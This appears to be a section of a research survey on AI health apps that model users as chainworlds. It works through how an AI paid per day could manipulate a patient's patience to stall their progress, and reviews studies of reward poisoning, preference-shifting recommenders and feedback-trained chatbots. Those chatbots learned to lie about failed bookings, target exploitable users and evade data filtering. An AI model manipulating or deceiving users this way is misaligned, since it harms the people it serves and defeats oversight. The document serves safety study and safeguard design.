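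The same AI would help people who are farther from the goal. In this example people quit only on days when they skip, so every session adds a paid day at no risk. If messages carry no penalty, the best policy for someone at s_1 is to raise γ at s_1 and s_2, stay silent at s_3 and lower γ at s_4. The expected number of paid days is 13 under this policy, 10 if the AI never intervenes and 4 if it helps the person finish. For the first three days, the person could not tell this app from an honest one.

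A fall in γ from 0.5 to 0.1 is large. A smaller fall, to 0.2, would stop the person at s_3, where any γ below about 0.38 is enough, but not at s_4.

### Environment poisoning

Security researchers have studied this kind of interference in general form. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants an agent to follow a certain policy and can alter the rewards or transition probabilities of the agent's MDP. The attacker looks for the smallest alteration that works, because a small one is harder to detect. For an attack on rewards, the problem is to

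minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ so that ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

Here R is the original reward function, R̂ is the altered one, and π† is the attacker's target policy. ρ is a policy's average reward per step after the alteration, and ε is a safety margin.

With five states and two actions, there are 31 policies other than the target, and with 100 states there are about 10³⁰. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are five in the first case and 100 in the second. They also give a formula for the case where the attacker alters only the rewards of unwanted actions. Suppose taking an unwanted action in one state would earn the agent 0.2 more per step, the agent would then spend a quarter of its time in that state, and ε is 0.1. The attacker must reduce that action's reward by (0.2 + 0.1)/0.25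 = 1.2.

An attack on rewards can always succeed, but an attack on transition probabilities may fail. For example, if every action in every state has the same reward, changing where actions lead makes no difference. In a simulation with four states, attacks on transition probabilities became impossible once ε exceeded 0.85.

The attacks work on agents that plan and on agents that learn. If the attacker alters only the results of unwanted actions, a learner gradually stops trying those actions, so the average amount the attacker has to alter falls towards zero. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer version of the work, covers an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

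These results concern software agents that do not discount the future and whose task never ends, so they don't apply directly to a chainworld. The attacker in these results also knows the agent's MDP exactly. But we can ask the same question about the person in the worked example. The table shows how far each parameter would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the person stopped exercising.

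| Parameter | Original value | Value that stops them at s_4 | Value that stops them at s_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Burden | −1 | −4.9 | −1.6 |
| Value of the goal | 10 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Believed chance of progress | 1 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A person two sessions from the goal is much easier to stop than a person one session from it. At s_3, an attacker would only have to raise moderate doubts about whether the exercises work.

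### When the effects last

In the basic model, an AI has to send someone a message every day to hold them at s_4. If each message carried a penalty equal to a day's payment, holding them there would earn nothing, and the AI would do better to let them finish. This protection assumes that interventions wear off after one step. If a single message lowered γ to 0.1 permanently, the AI would incur the penalty once and still expect to gain nine days' payment.

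Lasting effects also change which messages are worth sending. Suppose each message permanently adds 0.2 to the γ of someone who is at s_0 with a γ of 0.5. After the first message their γ is 0.7 and they still skip. After the second it is 0.9, and they will complete the whole course without further help. In the basic model the AI would never send the first message, because it wouldn't change what the person does that day. Here the first message is useful because it prepares the person for the second. An AI with a different objective would also gain from making people easier to steer.

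An AI could also gain from making people easier to predict. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people so that their stated preferences fit the model an AI assumes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs.) The equivalent in BMRL would be to make patients behave more like a chainworld instead of improving the chainworld's fit to their behaviour.

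Lasting effects also make it harder to say who should judge the outcome. At s_0, the person with a γ of 0.5 would rather give up than do the full course. The two messages permanently raise γ to 0.9, and at that value the course is worth 1.81 and giving up is worth 0.47. The AI's intervention therefore looks good partly because it changed the person who evaluates it.

### Which version of the person counts

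Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model for this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to an ordinary MDP. This state includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function

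T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the AI's action a changes both the situation, from s to s′, and the person, from θ to θ′.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first has a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one has a reward of 100. The total over three steps is 100, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each scored by his preferences at the time, will convert him. No policy is best under both the reward function Bob starts with and the one he has after conversion, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*.

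We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For example, Bob's rewards could equally describe someone who hates their first week of exercise and then comes to love it.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the AI.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
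|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop any better than that |
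| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step at a time | Makes the AI less capable and still allows some harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person whom the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose that version |
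| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often rules out everything except inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective, and the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the final or myopic one. BMRL seems closest to the privileged objective, because its AI works towards the person's stated goal and the designer treats the parameters that hinder progress towards it as faults.

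The initial objective is unsafe, even though the AI gains nothing from changing the standard it is judged by. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he dislikes the life, with a reward of −10 at every step. An AI that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway. A shoulder app could likewise keep encouraging someone who set an ambitious goal in the first week and now regrets it.

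Shortening the AI's planning horizon does not reliably help either. For a simple class of cases in which preferences change permanently, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed person would give the AI a higher average reward in the long run, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile for the AI. A short horizon rules out such slow changes, but it also leaves the later harm from other kinds of influence out of the AI's planning. Clickbait, for instance, gets immediate attention but later reduces users' trust in the recommendations. The bandit algorithms common in health apps look only one step ahead, so they could similarly learn to send an alarming message that gets a patient to complete today's session but leads them to ignore the next message.

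The ParetoUD objective ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) allows only policies under which every version of the person does at least as well as if the AI did nothing. Among these, it selects one where making any version better off would make another worse off. The DR-MDP has no discount factor γ, but the same test works when the AI can change a person's γ. For a person three sessions from the goal, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 fails the test because the impatient version would still rather give up. A badge passes if it cuts today's burden by at least 0.59, because even the impatient version is then no worse off. The test would therefore allow generous badges but forbid raising γ, which is BMRL's most distinctive intervention.

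This may be too strict for someone who has asked for help with their impatience. Such a person has a preference about how their own preferences should change, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge their model cannot directly represent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. It concludes that designers must make assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences count before they can say what an aligned AI should do.

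### Recommenders that move their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences respond to a recommender. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users engage most with items that point the same way. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' tastes towards those parts.

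The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over time. A third had a long-term objective with two extra terms, one scoring the chosen items by the user's initial preferences and the other by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. The random recommendations stand in for having no recommender.

| Score for the items users chose | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term with extra terms |
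|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that had no value by the users' original tastes. The extra terms largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement. It therefore shows that a recommender can learn to shift preferences, but not how often real ones do.

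Their method needs a model that predicts how users will react to recommendations they have not yet seen. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model trained on data from the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. It predicts whether someone will like, share, save, dislike or comment on an item. A company could use such a model to look for harmful shifts before releasing a recommender, or to train the recommender to increase engagement.

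### Chatbots that learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In each round the model talked with these users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

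The model had been safety-trained and rarely behaved badly at first, but it learned harmful strategies within a few rounds. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

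In another experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded this encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. BMRL is meant to personalise in this way, since its AI also learns what each person responds to. A therapy app that learned from daily ratings could find the patients most grateful for permission to skip.

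Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate users and their feedback, and wrote the instructions that made some of those users exploitable. They concede that one of their settings is unrealistic, because users who take the harmful action always enjoy it. But companies do train models on feedback from real users, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites OpenAI's disclosures that year, which drew attention to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, as a risk of such training.

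Other recent work describes behaviour similar to that of the app that earns by the day. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts replies that steer people towards longer or repeated use as manipulative chatbot behaviour. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving their wishes.

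### How persuasive current models are

An AI can exploit these incentives only if it can influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

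The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. When it had to reply at human speed and with messages of human length, coached experts did as well as it did. For BMRL, this suggests that a current model might be especially effective at changing what patients believe about their exercises. The information it gives them could be accurate. The experiments did not test whether an AI can make someone more or less patient for weeks.

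A model can be persuasive without being manipulative, so researchers need to measure the two separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's *propensity* (how much it uses manipulative techniques) from its *efficacy* (how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour). Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with real stakes for participants. An evaluation of a therapy app would need both measures, because the app could use manipulative techniques that don't work, or change patients' behaviour by honest means.

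### Safeguards

Williams and colleagues tested two ways of preventing the behaviour their models had learned. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, the harmful behaviour fell little. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched to another form of deception. It stopped claiming falsely that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model almost always justified harmful replies there as good for the user.

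The penalty on preference shifts in the recommender study did better, but that test was also a simulation. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a user model learned from past behaviour. The learned model overestimated the manipulative recommender's combined score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but still ranked that recommender far below the one with the penalty.

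Adapting this penalty to BMRL would be difficult. Without the app, many patients would remain impatient and quit, so a penalty on every change from that outcome would penalise the help they asked for. A designer could instead penalise only changes that outlast the programme or spread beyond it, but would then have to measure those changes.

A simpler safeguard is to limit what the AI can change. If it may only raise γ and reduce burden, it cannot hold anyone at s_4. Nofshin and colleagues' simulations already have this restriction, but their AI always had an incentive to get people to the goal, so the simulations do not test whether the restriction works as a safeguard. The restriction also does not fix a bad objective. An AI rewarded by the day could still withhold its help from someone at s_2, who would stay for ten days on average without a message but only three with one.

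Because the human model is small, an auditor can also inspect the parameters the AI has inferred. In a chainworld with constant parameters, anyone who exercises at one level also exercises at every higher level. An auditor could look for patients who break this pattern, such as one who exercises at s_3 and then keeps skipping at s_4. Some patients would stop there for innocent reasons, such as a painful last phase. The auditor would also need the log of interventions, because an AI that looked only at the skipped days might record a low γ that its own messages had caused.

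Users could also set the objective themselves, which would prevent the company from choosing one that conflicts with theirs. The designer would then have to decide what happens when users change it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An app could let users decide in advance how binding their instructions are, or delay each change by a day. The delay would often give a passing temptation time to fade, while still allowing a considered change of mind. But it would not protect against lasting influence, because Bob, once converted, would still ask for conspiracy theories the next day.
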